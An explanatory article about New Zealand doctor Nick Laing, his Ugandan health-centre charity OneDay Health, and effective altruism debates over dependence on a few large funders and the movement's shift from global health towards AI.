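# Nick Laing on funding concentration and the place of global health in effective altruism

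## Nick Laing and the main funders of effective altruism

Nick Laing is a New Zealand doctor who has lived in northern Uganda for more than a decade. He co-founded and directs OneDay Health, a non-profit that opens nurse-led health centres in villages far from other care. He often writes on the EA Forum, the main public discussion site of effective altruism (EA). Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money and time, and then do it. One couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gives more of the movement's money than anyone else, and over the past decade many members have turned from global poverty towards the risks of artificial intelligence. Laing has commented on both, and on how the movement talks about people in poor countries, mostly in short posts and replies over several years.

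### OneDay Health

Laing comes from Christchurch and studied medicine at the University of Otago. The Anglican Church in New Zealand paid for his first post in Uganda, as a medical officer at a Catholic hospital. In a July 2025 autobiographical post, he recalls that his neighbours there attended trainings run by large international charities, praised the charities on camera and complained in private that nothing in their lives had changed. A friend then recommended *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism. Laing read it at about 30, forgot about the movement for a year, and came across it again through a student group at Cambridge, where he took a master's degree in public health. His thesis compared the cost-effectiveness of different ways of delivering care, and he concluded that very small health centres could probably do more good than larger facilities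 or his own work as a doctor.

By then he had opened a few such centres with Emmanuel (Emma) Ochola, a Ugandan nurse. OneDay Health's *Management Team* page lists a third co-founder, Pranav. The organisation looks for what it calls healthcare black holes, which are remote rural areas more than five kilometres from a government facility. In *Health AIM* (2023), Ochola describes the mapping tool that staff use to find them. Each centre has one nurse in one room, with written guidelines for about 30 common conditions and more than 50 medicines.

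DRK Foundation, a philanthropic funder that has backed OneDay Health since 2025, gives the latest count on its *OneDay Health* page as 74 centres and 417,000 patients. The organisation opened 24 centres in 2025 and plans to have more than 120 by 2027. It had 36 in August 2023, according to *Calling home Dr Nick Laing in Northern Uganda* (2023), an item on the New Zealand public radio station RNZ. A new centre costs $4,000 to open. Patients pay up to $2 a visit and save about $3 on transport. DRK Foundation says these fees cover the running costs, but Laing reported in 2023 that they covered only 75 per cent, down from nearly all three years earlier, which he blamed on Covid, inflation and a weak economy. He had also closed 8 of the 46 centres opened by then because too few patients came.

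### Laing's cost estimate and its weak point

In 2023 Laing published an estimate of what a centre achieves, and he thought it looked better than the best programmes of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to cost-effective global health work. He measured the benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. For each of four diseases, he took the average burden of a case in Uganda and reduced it to allow for wrong diagnoses and failed treatments. He estimated, for example, that treating a child under five for malaria averts 0.179 DALYs. He then multiplied these figures by the number of patients an average centre treated each month in 2022, and added a smaller benefit from injectable contraception.

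The total was 13.7 DALYs per centre per month, including 10.3 from malaria. Donors paid $137.50 per centre per month, with $87.50 going towards running costs and $50 covering a $3,000 launch cost spread over five years. That is about $10 per DALY, or $820 per life saved, counting a life as 82 years. Including most of what patients pay raised the cost per life saved to $1,766. For comparison, a commenter on the 2024 annual review of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advises Moskovitz and Tuna, used roughly $5,000 per life for GiveWell's top charities.

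It is hard to know what would have happened to patients without the centre. Some would have gone untreated, while others would have travelled further and received the same pills a day later. Laing had no data to distinguish the two groups, so he used the national average burden, which mixes people who got prompt treatment with people who got late treatment or none. He called this "probably the weakest link" in the model. The average may understate the benefit, since his patients have worse access to care than most Ugandans, or overstate it, since many of them would have found treatment elsewhere. A randomised trial would have helped, but he estimated it would have cost five to ten times the organisation's annual budget.

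One reader, who had donated to OneDay Health, suggested a deliberately harsh version that credits a centre with only a quarter of the DALYs. That raises the cost to donors to about $40 per DALY, or about $3,300 per life, which is still below $5,000 even before counting the money that patients save. But the quarter was a guess, and Laing warned that a director who assesses his own organisation is likely to be biased. His simulation of an earlier version of the model gave a range from half to double the central figure, and he thought even that range was far too narrow. The estimate makes a fair case for a trial, but it is not reliable enough to rank OneDay Health against charities that have already had one.

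### His standing in the debate

Laing, who posts as NickLaing, is well known on the forum and has more than 10,000 points of karma, the score users build up from one another's votes. His most popular post, from February 2024, describes a trial of helping three sick children individually and earned 413 points. In June and July 2025 he wrote two posts questioning GiveWell's judgement, one about a grant for "technical support units" and one about its estimate for the charity New Incentives. Karma gives a user's votes more weight on the site but no say over grants, and Laing holds no position at any of the large funders.

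He does have something to gain from their decisions, since he would benefit if more of the movement's money went to global health. He also has first-hand experience of seeking grants for a small organisation. In November 2024 he wrote in *NickLaing's Quick takes* (2023), a page of his short posts since July 2023, that he had twice applied for "EA adjacent funding" and had found the process perhaps ten times less work than other applications. His income does not depend only on the movement's money. Besides DRK Foundation, the Mulago Foundation, which backs people working on poverty, chose him as a fellow in 2025.

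Laing's record on the forum suggests that his interest as a possible applicant for GiveWell funding does not dictate what he writes. In April 2025 he wrote that if GiveWell funded his organisation, OneDay Health, it "might only make slightly better use of that money" than the next recipient. Two months earlier, when the United States cut its foreign aid, he reported that the cuts were hurting his nurses and patients. But in the same post he criticised a United Nations warning of 6.3 million additional AIDS deaths over five years as a wild exaggeration, because governments and families would pay for some of the drugs. He later argued that the number would be about half that even if everyone on American-funded drugs went without treatment.

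Laing does not oppose work on AI. In September 2023 he called himself "a mostly-neartermist", a forum term for someone who prioritizes people and animals alive now, and said he was enamoured of a front page that for once had no AI content. He then asked people who work on AI safety to write about their jobs, because he wanted to understand how they kept going when progress was so hard to see.

### The causes that divide the movement

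Effective altruists group the problems they might work on or donate to into broad cause areas. Global health and development aims to reduce disease and poverty in low-income countries, through work such as malaria prevention and cash transfers. Animal welfare is mostly about farmed animals. A third group of causes concerns global catastrophic risks, above all engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Many people care about these risks because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. But someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade can worry about it without being a longtermist, for the sake of people already alive.

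In its early years the movement was best known for promoting global health charities, according to the podcast episode *David Thorstad evidence uncertainty and existential risk*. The division that opened later is partly about values and partly about evidence. Researchers can count deaths from malaria before and after a programme, but nobody can observe how far a grant has lowered the chance of an engineered plague. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, tries to judge all causes by the same three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and what additional money could achieve. For individual grants, though, it uses numerical estimates in global health and relies on qualitative judgement for catastrophic risks.

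Laing saw a possible side effect of this in July 2023, after forum users had spent weeks scrutinising the statistics of the Happier Lives Institute, a small charity recommender. He suspected, with low certainty, that development organisations face closer scrutiny than AI organisations or funders do, and he wanted AI organisations and funders to get more of it. A user called lilly agreed about the imbalance and attributed it largely to development organisations having more data to check. Another regular, Jason, added that scarcer money had pushed global health funders to set higher standards.

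### Who owns, who recommends and who evaluates

Three organizations provide or direct most of the money Laing discusses in his comments. Good Ventures is the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, the latter a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. The couple have promised to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, employs the staff who choose causes, investigate applicants and recommend grants. GiveWell studies global health charities and publishes recommendations that any donor can follow.

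GiveWell (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017. Each organisation now has its own staff, money and governing body, but the boards overlap. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving pay no more than 20 per cent of GiveWell's operating expenses. This cap protects GiveWell's own budget from dependence on one donor, but it doesn't limit what the couple give to the charities that GiveWell recommends.

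Open Philanthropy recommends how to spend the couple's money but doesn't own it, which matters when someone on the forum blames "Open Phil" for a decision. In the 2024 review, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that Open Philanthropy was not a foundation and did "not ultimately control" the couple's personal resources. He expected them to keep following its advice closely, but said that Tuna had recently become more involved and that some choices staff would previously have made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

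Open Philanthropy also divided its work into two portfolios, global catastrophic risks and "global health and wellbeing". The second includes farm animals as well as people in poor countries, so its total covers more than the kind of work Laing does. One commenter on the review complained that the organisation did not discuss the split between the two.

### The new name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, partly because people confused it with other organisations. Gertler (2025), in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, told forum readers that journalists had mistaken it for part of OpenAI and that potential grantees had thought its staff worked for the Open Society Foundations. The larger reason was that it wanted to advise more donors. Its former programme areas became funds that outsiders can support. Coefficient Giving reported that it had directed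 over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time of the announcement. Gertler said its relationship to effective altruism would not change.

Laing replied that the reasons were sensible but that he did not love the name, which sounded "mathsy/nerdy/complicated" to him, though he said his instincts were probably wrong. When another user, David Nash, asked whether an adviser to multi-millionaires needed broad appeal, Laing answered that rich donors would be more likely to join if the public liked the brand. He warmed to the nickname CoGi. His comments in the thread were about branding and are not evidence of what he thinks about the movement's reliance on Good Ventures.

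### Money, attention and voice

Worries about the place of global health in effective altruism can concern money, attention or voice, and people who argue about them often shift from one to another. The worries about money concern grants and who makes them. Global health does have substantial funding, since Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026.

Members' attention, meaning what they read, discuss and build careers on, can shift while the grants stay where they are. In March 2025, around the time that the career adviser 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above), Laing wrote that the forum was becoming "a little thin on the ground for us Global Health Folks". This was partly because a well-funded organisation was publishing elsewhere. Lorenzo Buonanno replied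 to Laing that GiveWell published plenty of interesting research on its own site but over the past year had reposted only its hiring announcements to the forum.

Voice is partly about whose account of life in poor countries people take seriously. Laing lives in Uganda but is not Ugandan. When he published his cost estimate in 2023, a Ugandan reader named Annette told him that medicine shortages were a bigger obstacle than distance, because patients could find transport but would not travel to a health centre that had no medicine. She also asked why he was looking to other East African countries so soon, when other regions of Uganda had the same problem. Laing agreed that the shortages in government centres were enormous, but said that fixing the government system was not his organisation's business for now.

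## Dependence on a few large funders

Funding concentration means that one or a few donors supply most of a field's money. Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that organisations that raise or direct donations within effective altruism moved about $2 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving moved about half of it and GiveWell about a quarter. The third largest, Founders Pledge, moved about $180 million. Moskovitz and Tuna still supplied most of Coefficient Giving's half, and other donors supplied only about a fifth, based on figures in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

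If a dominant funder leaves, the groups that relied on it all have to look for new money at once, and nobody else gives on that scale. A dominant funder's mistakes also affect more grants than those of one donor among many. GiveWell, for example, measures value in units of doubling one person's consumption for a year, and counts saving a five-year-old's life as 134 units. If that weight is much too high or too low, every grant based on it errs in the same direction. Few people are in a position to notice. Moore counts only nine public-facing organisations in the movement with three or more full-time staff on evaluation or grantmaking.

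Grantees may also hold back criticism of a funder they cannot replace. In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team wrote on the forum that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises. A critic replied that Good Ventures was less tolerant, and that criticising Moskovitz in public could affect whether a grant went through. Earlier that year, Moskovitz had acknowledged that his decisions had a chilling effect on people at Open Philanthropy, though he said he had not intended it.

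### The Good Ventures update of 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants. It planned to keep increasing its giving elsewhere, but by default it would take on no new causes in the near term. Alexander Berger apologised to the grantees who lost out and told forum readers that "such a high degree of reliance on one funder" was a "structural risk", especially for work on catastrophic risks.

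The announcement did not list the sub-causes, so commenters pieced together a list that included wild animal welfare, work on insects and farmed shrimp, and research into whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Moskovitz explained in the thread that grants took "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as well as money, and that he wanted other donors to share that burden. Jason, the forum regular who had also commented on the Happier Lives Institute, argued that a funder whose past grants had shaped a field should leave it slowly. He compared the exits to a mass layoff, which calls for more notice than a single dismissal because everyone affected is looking for work at the same time.

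Some of the argument was over who had let the dependence grow. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building other channels for large donors and had declined to pay for them. One reader objected that those channels mostly served Jaan Tallinn, who was already giving. Habryka answered that he had designed the newer one to attract other donors. Moskovitz said he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He had thought the movement was gaining a second major source of money in FTX, until the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022.

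Laing's signed comments in the thread deal with reputation and openness rather than dependence on one donor. Habryka thought that research on digital minds was very unlikely to embarrass the movement. Laing disagreed, because even his well-educated friends found the spending strange. He imagined hostile coverage of millions going to robot minds that do not exist yet. He had first assumed that the funding cuts fell only on longtermist work. When Habryka told him that animal causes had lost money too, he corrected himself and asked for "an actual list of the defunded areas".

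In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures would now consider grants on digital minds, along with more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas. The closure had lasted little more than a year, but both it and the reopening depended on one couple's preferences. The areas that commenters said Good Ventures had left were almost entirely outside global health, so the episode is good evidence of the structural risk Berger described but does little to show that global health lost out.

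### Laing's request for a review of hits-based grants

Laing's most direct challenge to Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, is about results. Much of its work is hits-based giving, backing many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Open Philanthropy said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough.

Such a strategy is hard to judge from outside. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $1 million each, and each success is worth $30 million. Five successes would return $150 million on the $100 million spent, while three would return $90 million, a loss. A reader who sees a list of three successes cannot tell which portfolio they came from without knowing how many grants failed.

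Open Philanthropy at first expected to publish an in-depth review of each grant. Davis (2018) explained that hits-based giving had changed the organization's approach, because holding each grantee to account brings limited benefit when the funder expects most projects to fall short. That is a fair reason not to publish a review of every grant, but a weaker one for not reviewing the whole portfolio, since the successes are supposed to make up for the failures.

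In a 2026 comment, Laing wrote that he had asked "a few times" for a review of all the funder's hits-based giving, since enough years had passed to see much of what worked and what didn't. A simple version, proposed on the forum, would sort past grants into four groups, from a clear miss to a home run. GiveWell has started to publish "lookbacks", which compare past grants with its original expectations, and the first ones led it to change its estimates substantially.

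The closest Coefficient Giving comes to an answer is a list of its biggest wins in Berger's letter of March 2026. They include more than 100,000 lives saved through global health grants, late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine, early support for AI safety research, and better conditions for over 3 billion farm animals. Berger notes that Katharine Collins, a programme officer who co-invented the vaccine as a student, deserves much more credit for it than the later funding does. But he doesn't give the number or cost of the failures, so readers cannot answer Laing's question from the list.

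It is hard to tell how much difference even the apparently successful grants made. Berger's letter describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes cohorts of around 100, accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. People who get through such a selective process might have found those jobs anyway. Laing suggested a randomised trial of one intake, following both the candidates who got a place and those who did not. He answered the objection that every cohort counts by saying that little would be lost if the candidates near the cut-off were about equally good, though he granted that small cohorts would rule a trial out. He also wanted Coefficient Giving to set its criteria for a good outcome before any assessment began.

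Laing expects new money to make the problem worse. In the same 2026 comments, he wrote that Coefficient Giving had just started a $170 million fund for technical support to governments, and that even the head of the fund admitted there was very little evidence that such support does much. He credited GiveWell with trying to estimate the cost-effectiveness of this work, although a year earlier he had questioned one of its grants for such support. He suspected that much of the coming money would go to similarly speculative projects, because technology donors like risk and because large sums are easier to spend on them.

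Coefficient Giving has made nearly $18 million in separate grants to help governments decide which services to take over as foreign donors withdraw. There is a case for this, because a ministry that keeps a good programme running can reach more patients than any charity, but it is hard to show that the ministry kept the programme because of the advice. Laing's forecast has been only partly right so far. The largest new sum in 2026 went to GiveWell's recommendations, which have the strongest evidence in the portfolio.

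### Scrutiny of small charities and of funders

A related issue arose in 2023, when the Happier Lives Institute asked forum readers for between $200,000 and $1 million. Readers criticised in detail its analysis of StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression. Laing agreed with much of the criticism, but he was disheartened by the contrast with other organisations. The institute had published nearly everything and answered its critics at length, while others ignored questions and the threads dropped off the front page. He feared that groups would conclude that openness does them more harm than good.

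The user lilly defended the critics' points as specific and fair. Lilly argued that donations to the institute would probably have replaced donations to GiveWell rather than to MIRI, an AI safety research group, so GiveWell's standard of proof was the right one to apply. Another user objected that no young organisation could meet that standard, and that GiveWell could not have met it in its early years either. Lilly replied that the comparison was with a single GiveWell evaluation, since critics had concentrated on the institute's work on one charity. A third user thought the analysis failed to meet even a more basic standard than GiveWell's.

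Laing changed his mind somewhat after a reply from a user named Kristen. She compared the institute with other charity evaluators, which also face regular and robust criticism because they ask the public to give differently. A foundation does not need to persuade anyone to give differently, and a charity that delivers services needs to persuade only its funders. If she is right, much of the imbalance Laing saw comes from how organisations raise money. A group that appeals to hundreds of small donors has to argue its case in public, while a group with one large funder answers to a few programme officers in private. Going easier on small evaluators would not fix that, but a published review of the large funder's grants, which Laing has since asked for, would partly do so.

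### Whose money a charity uses

One remedy for concentration is to bring in donors from outside the movement, which Laing has argued for only in passing. In 2026 he described two reasonable positions on public relations, one of which was that a good reputation makes outside donors more receptive to the movement's ideas and helps them spend their money more cost-effectively. He has also asked whether anyone had lobbied the Gates Foundation about its support for poultry farming in Africa, and thought it might be feasible to change the foundation's course.

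Outside money can be worth more than it looks if it would otherwise have done little good. The counterfactual value of a grant is the good it does minus the good the same money would have done elsewhere. In a forum post about grants for innovation, Chang applied this to charities that attract new donors. The original funder deserves much credit if those donors would otherwise have given ineffectively or not at all, but zero or even negative credit if they would have given to something as good or better.

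The effect is large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a charity yields 50,000 of GiveWell's units for each $1 million. If GiveWell would otherwise have spent the money on programmes yielding 33,500, the net gain is 16,500. If a government would have spent it on something yielding about 5,000, the net gain is 45,000, worth as much as saving about 336 five-year-olds. But if the money comes from Open Philanthropy, and its marginal grants would have yielded about 70,000, the result is a net loss of 20,000 units.

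The last result depends heavily on the funder's alternatives, which have changed. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving put the threshold for its global health and wellbeing grants at roughly 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, compared with 6 for GiveWell. By that measure, its marginal dollar does three-quarters as much good as GiveWell's. If GiveWell's figure is still 33,500, Coefficient Giving's is about 25,000, and the loss of 20,000 becomes a gain of about 25,000.

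Government money looks like the best target in this arithmetic, but there are few chances to redirect it. Officials have their own priorities, and other groups lobby for the same budgets. If a campaign to move $1 million costs $100,000 that GiveWell could have used, or 3,350 units, it has to succeed more than about 7 per cent of the time to be worth running, and nobody can reliably know those odds in advance.

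### Whether global health is short of money

The Open Philanthropy staff member who defended its record in late 2024 also wrote that it had given "far more to global health and development work than to AI work". This referred to all its giving to date, and the yearly split has since changed. Moore made the following estimates for 2025 with the help of an AI model, and he calls them rough.

| Money moved in 2025 | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate |
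|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole movement, about $2 billion | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Coefficient Giving, about $1 billion | 35% | 50% | 10% | – |
| All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, about $490 million | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving moved about $350 million to global health and $500 million to catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Catastrophic risks' share of the whole movement's giving also grew from about 20 to 30 per cent in one year. Global health still received the most, largely because everything GiveWell raised went there.

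AI's share of funding can grow without global health funding shrinking. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a forum analysis of grant databases, first reported that total funding was falling and that AI was squeezing global health. Its author withdrew some of these observations after readers supplied missing figures. The fuller data showed that GiveWell's funding held steady while total funding grew.

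GiveWell has grown quickly since then. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and it expects the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). About $50 million of the 2026 grants fill gaps that foreign aid cuts left in family planning, HIV treatment and malaria prevention. GiveWell says that needs still far exceed what it expects to raise, so global health is short of money relative to the number of preventable deaths, even though it has more money within effective altruism than ever before.

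### The $1 billion grant

Most of that growth comes from Coefficient Giving's decision on 23 July 2026 to raise its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes this as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". The sum nearly doubles the total it had committed to them over the previous decade.

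Coefficient Giving's main reason for spending now rather than later is that it expects much more money from Good Ventures and others. Coefficient Giving (2025) had already reported that Good Ventures' available assets were up roughly 50 per cent since the end of 2023. If rich new donors are about to fund the best remaining programmes, a dollar saved for later will buy less than a dollar spent now. Charities also need time to hire and expand before they can use larger sums well. A secondary reason is that advanced AI, if it goes safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health grants in future.

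More money allows funders to accept less exceptional programmes. In 2026 GiveWell lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which it thinks may add around $90 million in grants this year. Coefficient Giving halved its own threshold, so a health programme now has to save a year of healthy life for $100 or less, instead of $50. This could matter to an organisation like Laing's OneDay Health. His deliberately harsh estimate for it is about $86 per year of healthy life when most of what patients pay is included. If a trial confirmed that figure, OneDay Health would meet the new threshold but not the old one.

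The same grant makes GiveWell far more dependent on one source. GiveWell moved about $490 million in 2025, excluding money from Coefficient Giving. If other donors give the same amount in 2026, the original $175 million would have been about a quarter of that year's total, whereas $1 billion would be about two-thirds. Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors and runs a global health fund that competes for their money, called it an outstanding grant that does nothing for "the fragile architecture of the space". He advised people who give thousands of dollars a year to carry on as before, and people who give millions to build up other organisations instead of adding to GiveWell's pool.

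Calum, a GiveWell employee writing in a personal capacity, disputed the idea that GiveWell would have no use for more money. Earlier in the year, many people had assumed that it could spend at most $500 million to $600 million, but it roughly doubled its plans once more money was available. Lewars replied that GiveWell had granted less than it received in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and asked whether Calum would bet on it spending more than it took in that year. Both could be right, since an organisation's spending can grow quickly while its income grows faster.

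The head of Fortify Health, a flour-fortification charity that GiveWell funds, welcomed the grant but worried that it could leave out newer and locally led groups, because an evaluator with limited staff can move large sums most easily through large international charities. He wanted funders to reserve some money for small and medium-sized organisations. The grant does spread power in one respect, since Good Ventures supplies the money but GiveWell's researchers choose the programmes. A second organisation therefore now directs a much larger share of the couple's giving.

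Coefficient Giving did not say whose wealth it was counting on besides Good Ventures', mentioning only "some extremely volatile assets". Lewars took this to mean AI companies. Moore expects a "third wave" of donors from the AI industry, some of them long-standing members of the movement, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give away 10 per cent of his income. Neither Moore nor Coefficient Giving estimates how much Anthropic's founders and staff will give. When a forum user asked why anyone was so confident, another replied that private information suggested there would be a great deal of money, including for global health.

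Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) breaks the forecast into three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that which goes to global health and wellbeing. These are multiplied together, so if each turns out to be half of what donors expect, global health gets an eighth of the expected money. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. But a shortfall will affect charities that hire for a larger budget now much more than an unexpected surplus will.

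The new donors would also not be fully independent of one another if their wealth depends on the same few companies. Laing has commented on such ties only in AI safety, where he described immense conflicts of interest between AI companies and the groups that check their models, including overlapping sources of funding. He called the arrangement "compromised and far from ideal" but preferred it to no checks.

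In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it wanted global health to become "less dependent on any single funder, including us". It invited proposals for new funds, each with one manager responsible for solving a particular problem. It offered between $200,000 and $10 million to develop an idea, and from $10 million to more than $50 million for funds ready to operate at scale. It will favour funds that could later absorb at least $100 million from other donors, but until those donors appear, the new funds will depend on the same couple as the old ones.

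## The shift of attention and recruitment from global health to AI

Global health receives about half of the money in effective altruism but a much smaller share of its career advice and online discussion. Laing has raised this mainly with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their jobs, using a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls. Laing calls the website a "front door" to effective altruism because many people discover the movement there, although the staff do not see recruitment as their main purpose.

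### A request for near-term content

Around 2023, Laing suggested in a forum post that perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the site's content should cover near-term causes, and that this content should be easier to find. Factory farming and easily preventable illness were then 19th and 20th on the site's list of problems, below space governance and the risks of manufacturing things atom by atom.

Laing granted, for the sake of argument, that longtermist causes are by far the most important and that the vast majority of effective altruists should work on them. He also assumed that most of the public finds near-term causes more attractive, and that 80,000 Hours is an important gateway to the movement. He did not necessarily believe all of these claims.

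He thought that, on these assumptions, more near-term content might eventually produce more longtermist workers. Many people arrive wanting to help those alive now, and some change their focus after a few years. He had met many forum members who had done so, but he had no statistics. A more appealing introduction would also help the movement grow. Some readers would never work on longtermist causes, because they doubted them or were too far into a career in medicine to take up machine learning. They might still move to a much better near-term job if the site helped them. He also thought the change would show newcomers and journalists that longtermists care about people alive today.

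The argument about future longtermist workers is the one most likely to persuade a longtermist, but it depends on numbers Laing did not have. Suppose new articles on global health lead 100 extra people to change career, and 10 of them later move to AI safety. AI safety gains workers overall only if the same articles divert fewer than 10 other people from AI safety to global health.

Laing raised that danger himself. He also admitted that it would be somewhat disingenuous to promote near-term causes mainly to find longtermist workers. He said that since 80,000 Hours exists to help people do more good at work, its staff should not have to shape their content to grow the movement.

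Staff gave similar reasons for declining. One wrote that they did not want to mislead readers about which problems they thought most pressing, that the career guide, podcast and job board already covered some near-term causes, and that any spare capacity would probably do more good if spent on mid-career advice. Michelle, who worked on the one-to-one side, said that covering many more areas would take a much larger staff. She was sad that anyone might think her colleagues did not care about present suffering, and said she found it hard to choose between problems. Laing told her that putting some of those feelings on the website would make it seem more compassionate.

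One reader, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, gave Laing's recruitment argument some support. The researcher had found 80,000 Hours in 2019 as a medical student with a long-standing interest in global health, and estimated a 20 to 40 per cent chance that they would not have applied for its advice had they known how longtermist it was. This is one person's guess about a decision made years earlier. The story also strengthens Laing's own objection about honesty, since the student applied partly because they did not know the organisation's priorities.

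Another user objected to the vocabulary because nuclear war had seemed a very near-term danger in spring 2022, when politicians were calling for a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and many people in AI safety regard their problem as near-term too. Laing accepted that the terms were fuzzy and said he used them because others did. A third user preferred Open Philanthropy's labels, "global health and wellbeing" and "global catastrophic risks", which describe the subject of the work. Better labels would make Laing's request more precise, but a reader who wanted to work on malaria would still have had to scroll a long way down the page.

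Commenters also mentioned Probably Good, a newer career advice organization that covers global health and animals more than 80,000 Hours does. Laing thought its material on medicine was outstanding, but he guessed that 80,000 Hours had 100 to 1,000 times as many visitors. If he is right, Probably Good could fill the gap in advice long before it reached enough people to make up for the lost recruitment.

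### The change of strategy in 2025

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours moved further from what Laing had asked for. It announced that it would focus new work on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, because companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030 and governments had not yet settled the rules. Its staff had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016. Existing articles would stay online, but staff would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and list fewer such jobs. About 12 of the 38 main podcast episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, and staff expected the share to reach about 80 per cent over the next two years. If the total number of episodes stayed the same, those on other topics would fall from about 26 a year to about 8.

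Laing replied that he was "a little sad and confused". He objected partly to the tone of the announcement, which barely acknowledged that it might hurt people working in global health and animal welfare. He also thought 80,000 Hours' strategy might send fewer people into AI safety than one that kept AI as the clear first priority while helping readers make up their own minds between causes. Before the announcement, he would have recommended the organisation to anyone thinking about their future, with the reservation that it focused a bit too much on AI, but he now expected to point people somewhere else.

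Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, apologised and said that he too had come to the movement through global health. "Our purpose is not to get people into EA," he wrote, but to help solve the world's most pressing problems. Laing answered that this might be the purpose, but that in practice the organisation played "an enormous role" in bringing people in. Both can be true, but an organisation that judges its choices by their consequences should count the recruits it loses, even if recruitment isn't its aim. One of Bowerman's colleagues called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", though worth taking. Another thought the audience might shrink but hoped that a more urgent message would attract older people.

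A commenter who works full-time on AI cited the movement's own survey to show what the shift put at risk. Most respondents did not name existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) as their top cause, and about 30 per cent said they would not have become involved without the movement's focus on the cause they cared about most. The co-founder of a French fundraising group warned that the movement could lose 13.5 per cent of its supply of new do-gooders because of the shift. Neither number measures what happened afterwards, since some of these people would have become involved by another route.

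One user also criticized the evidence for the change, pointing out that a forecasting question cited in the announcement counted an AI system as AGI if it passed a few benchmarks, assembled a model car and could imitate a human. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved.

Other commenters discussed whether 80,000 Hours owed anything to the causes it was leaving. One argued that career advice, unlike the forum or a university group, is not a natural monopoly, so an adviser is free to specialise because anyone can set up a rival. Another replied, in effect, that no rival could quickly match thirteen years of reputation and search rankings, and wanted the AI work to have a new name and a separate organisation. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, was weakly inclined against even a separate site, because building an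 audience would take time and she wanted the existing site to reflect how soon AGI might arrive.

An organiser of a student group at the University of Chicago expected to stop referring people to 80,000 Hours after they finished the group's introductory course. The organisers had already felt uneasy about presenting 80,000 Hours as a source of advice on every kind of career. Another user thought it far better for the organisation to be open about its views than to give "the mere appearance of openness".

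On 21 March 2025 NickLaing thanked the staff for answering their critics. At least five staff members had joined the discussion. He said this had made the organisation feel more caring and had helped him understand the decision, though he did not say that he now agreed with it.

### A possible feedback loop

Laing criticised one organisation's decision. In a separate thread, another forum user described how many such decisions might reinforce one another through community-building grants, which pay for things like conferences and student groups.

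In this user's account, the movement's main institutions get most of their money from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk team, so they give those risks more prominence. Members follow the institutions' lead, and some who care more about other causes gradually leave. Funders of global health and animal welfare then see that the community mostly works on other causes, and conclude that its institutions are a poor use of their money. The catastrophic-risk team then provides an even larger share of the institutions' funding, and the cycle repeats.

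A second participant compared the situation to a centre for medical studies that gets about 80 per cent of its money from people interested only in cardiology. Its managers would hire cardiologists and steer students towards cardiology. The participant thought this would be fine as long as the managers did not claim to speak for all of medicine.

Spending data fit the first part of the loop. Open Philanthropy had a community-building programme on its global health and wellbeing side, but it started only in July 2022, and its first-year budget of $10 million was much smaller than the catastrophic-risk side's. The reason for the difference is less clear. One user suggested that the staff saw community building in rich countries as an inefficient way to help anyone else, and so would have spent little on it even if every community member had cared most about global health. Another user believed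 that the programme had spent most of its budget in both of its first two years, which would mean that it was limited by its budget rather than by a lack of good applicants. But whoever set the budget may have kept it low for the reason the first user gave.

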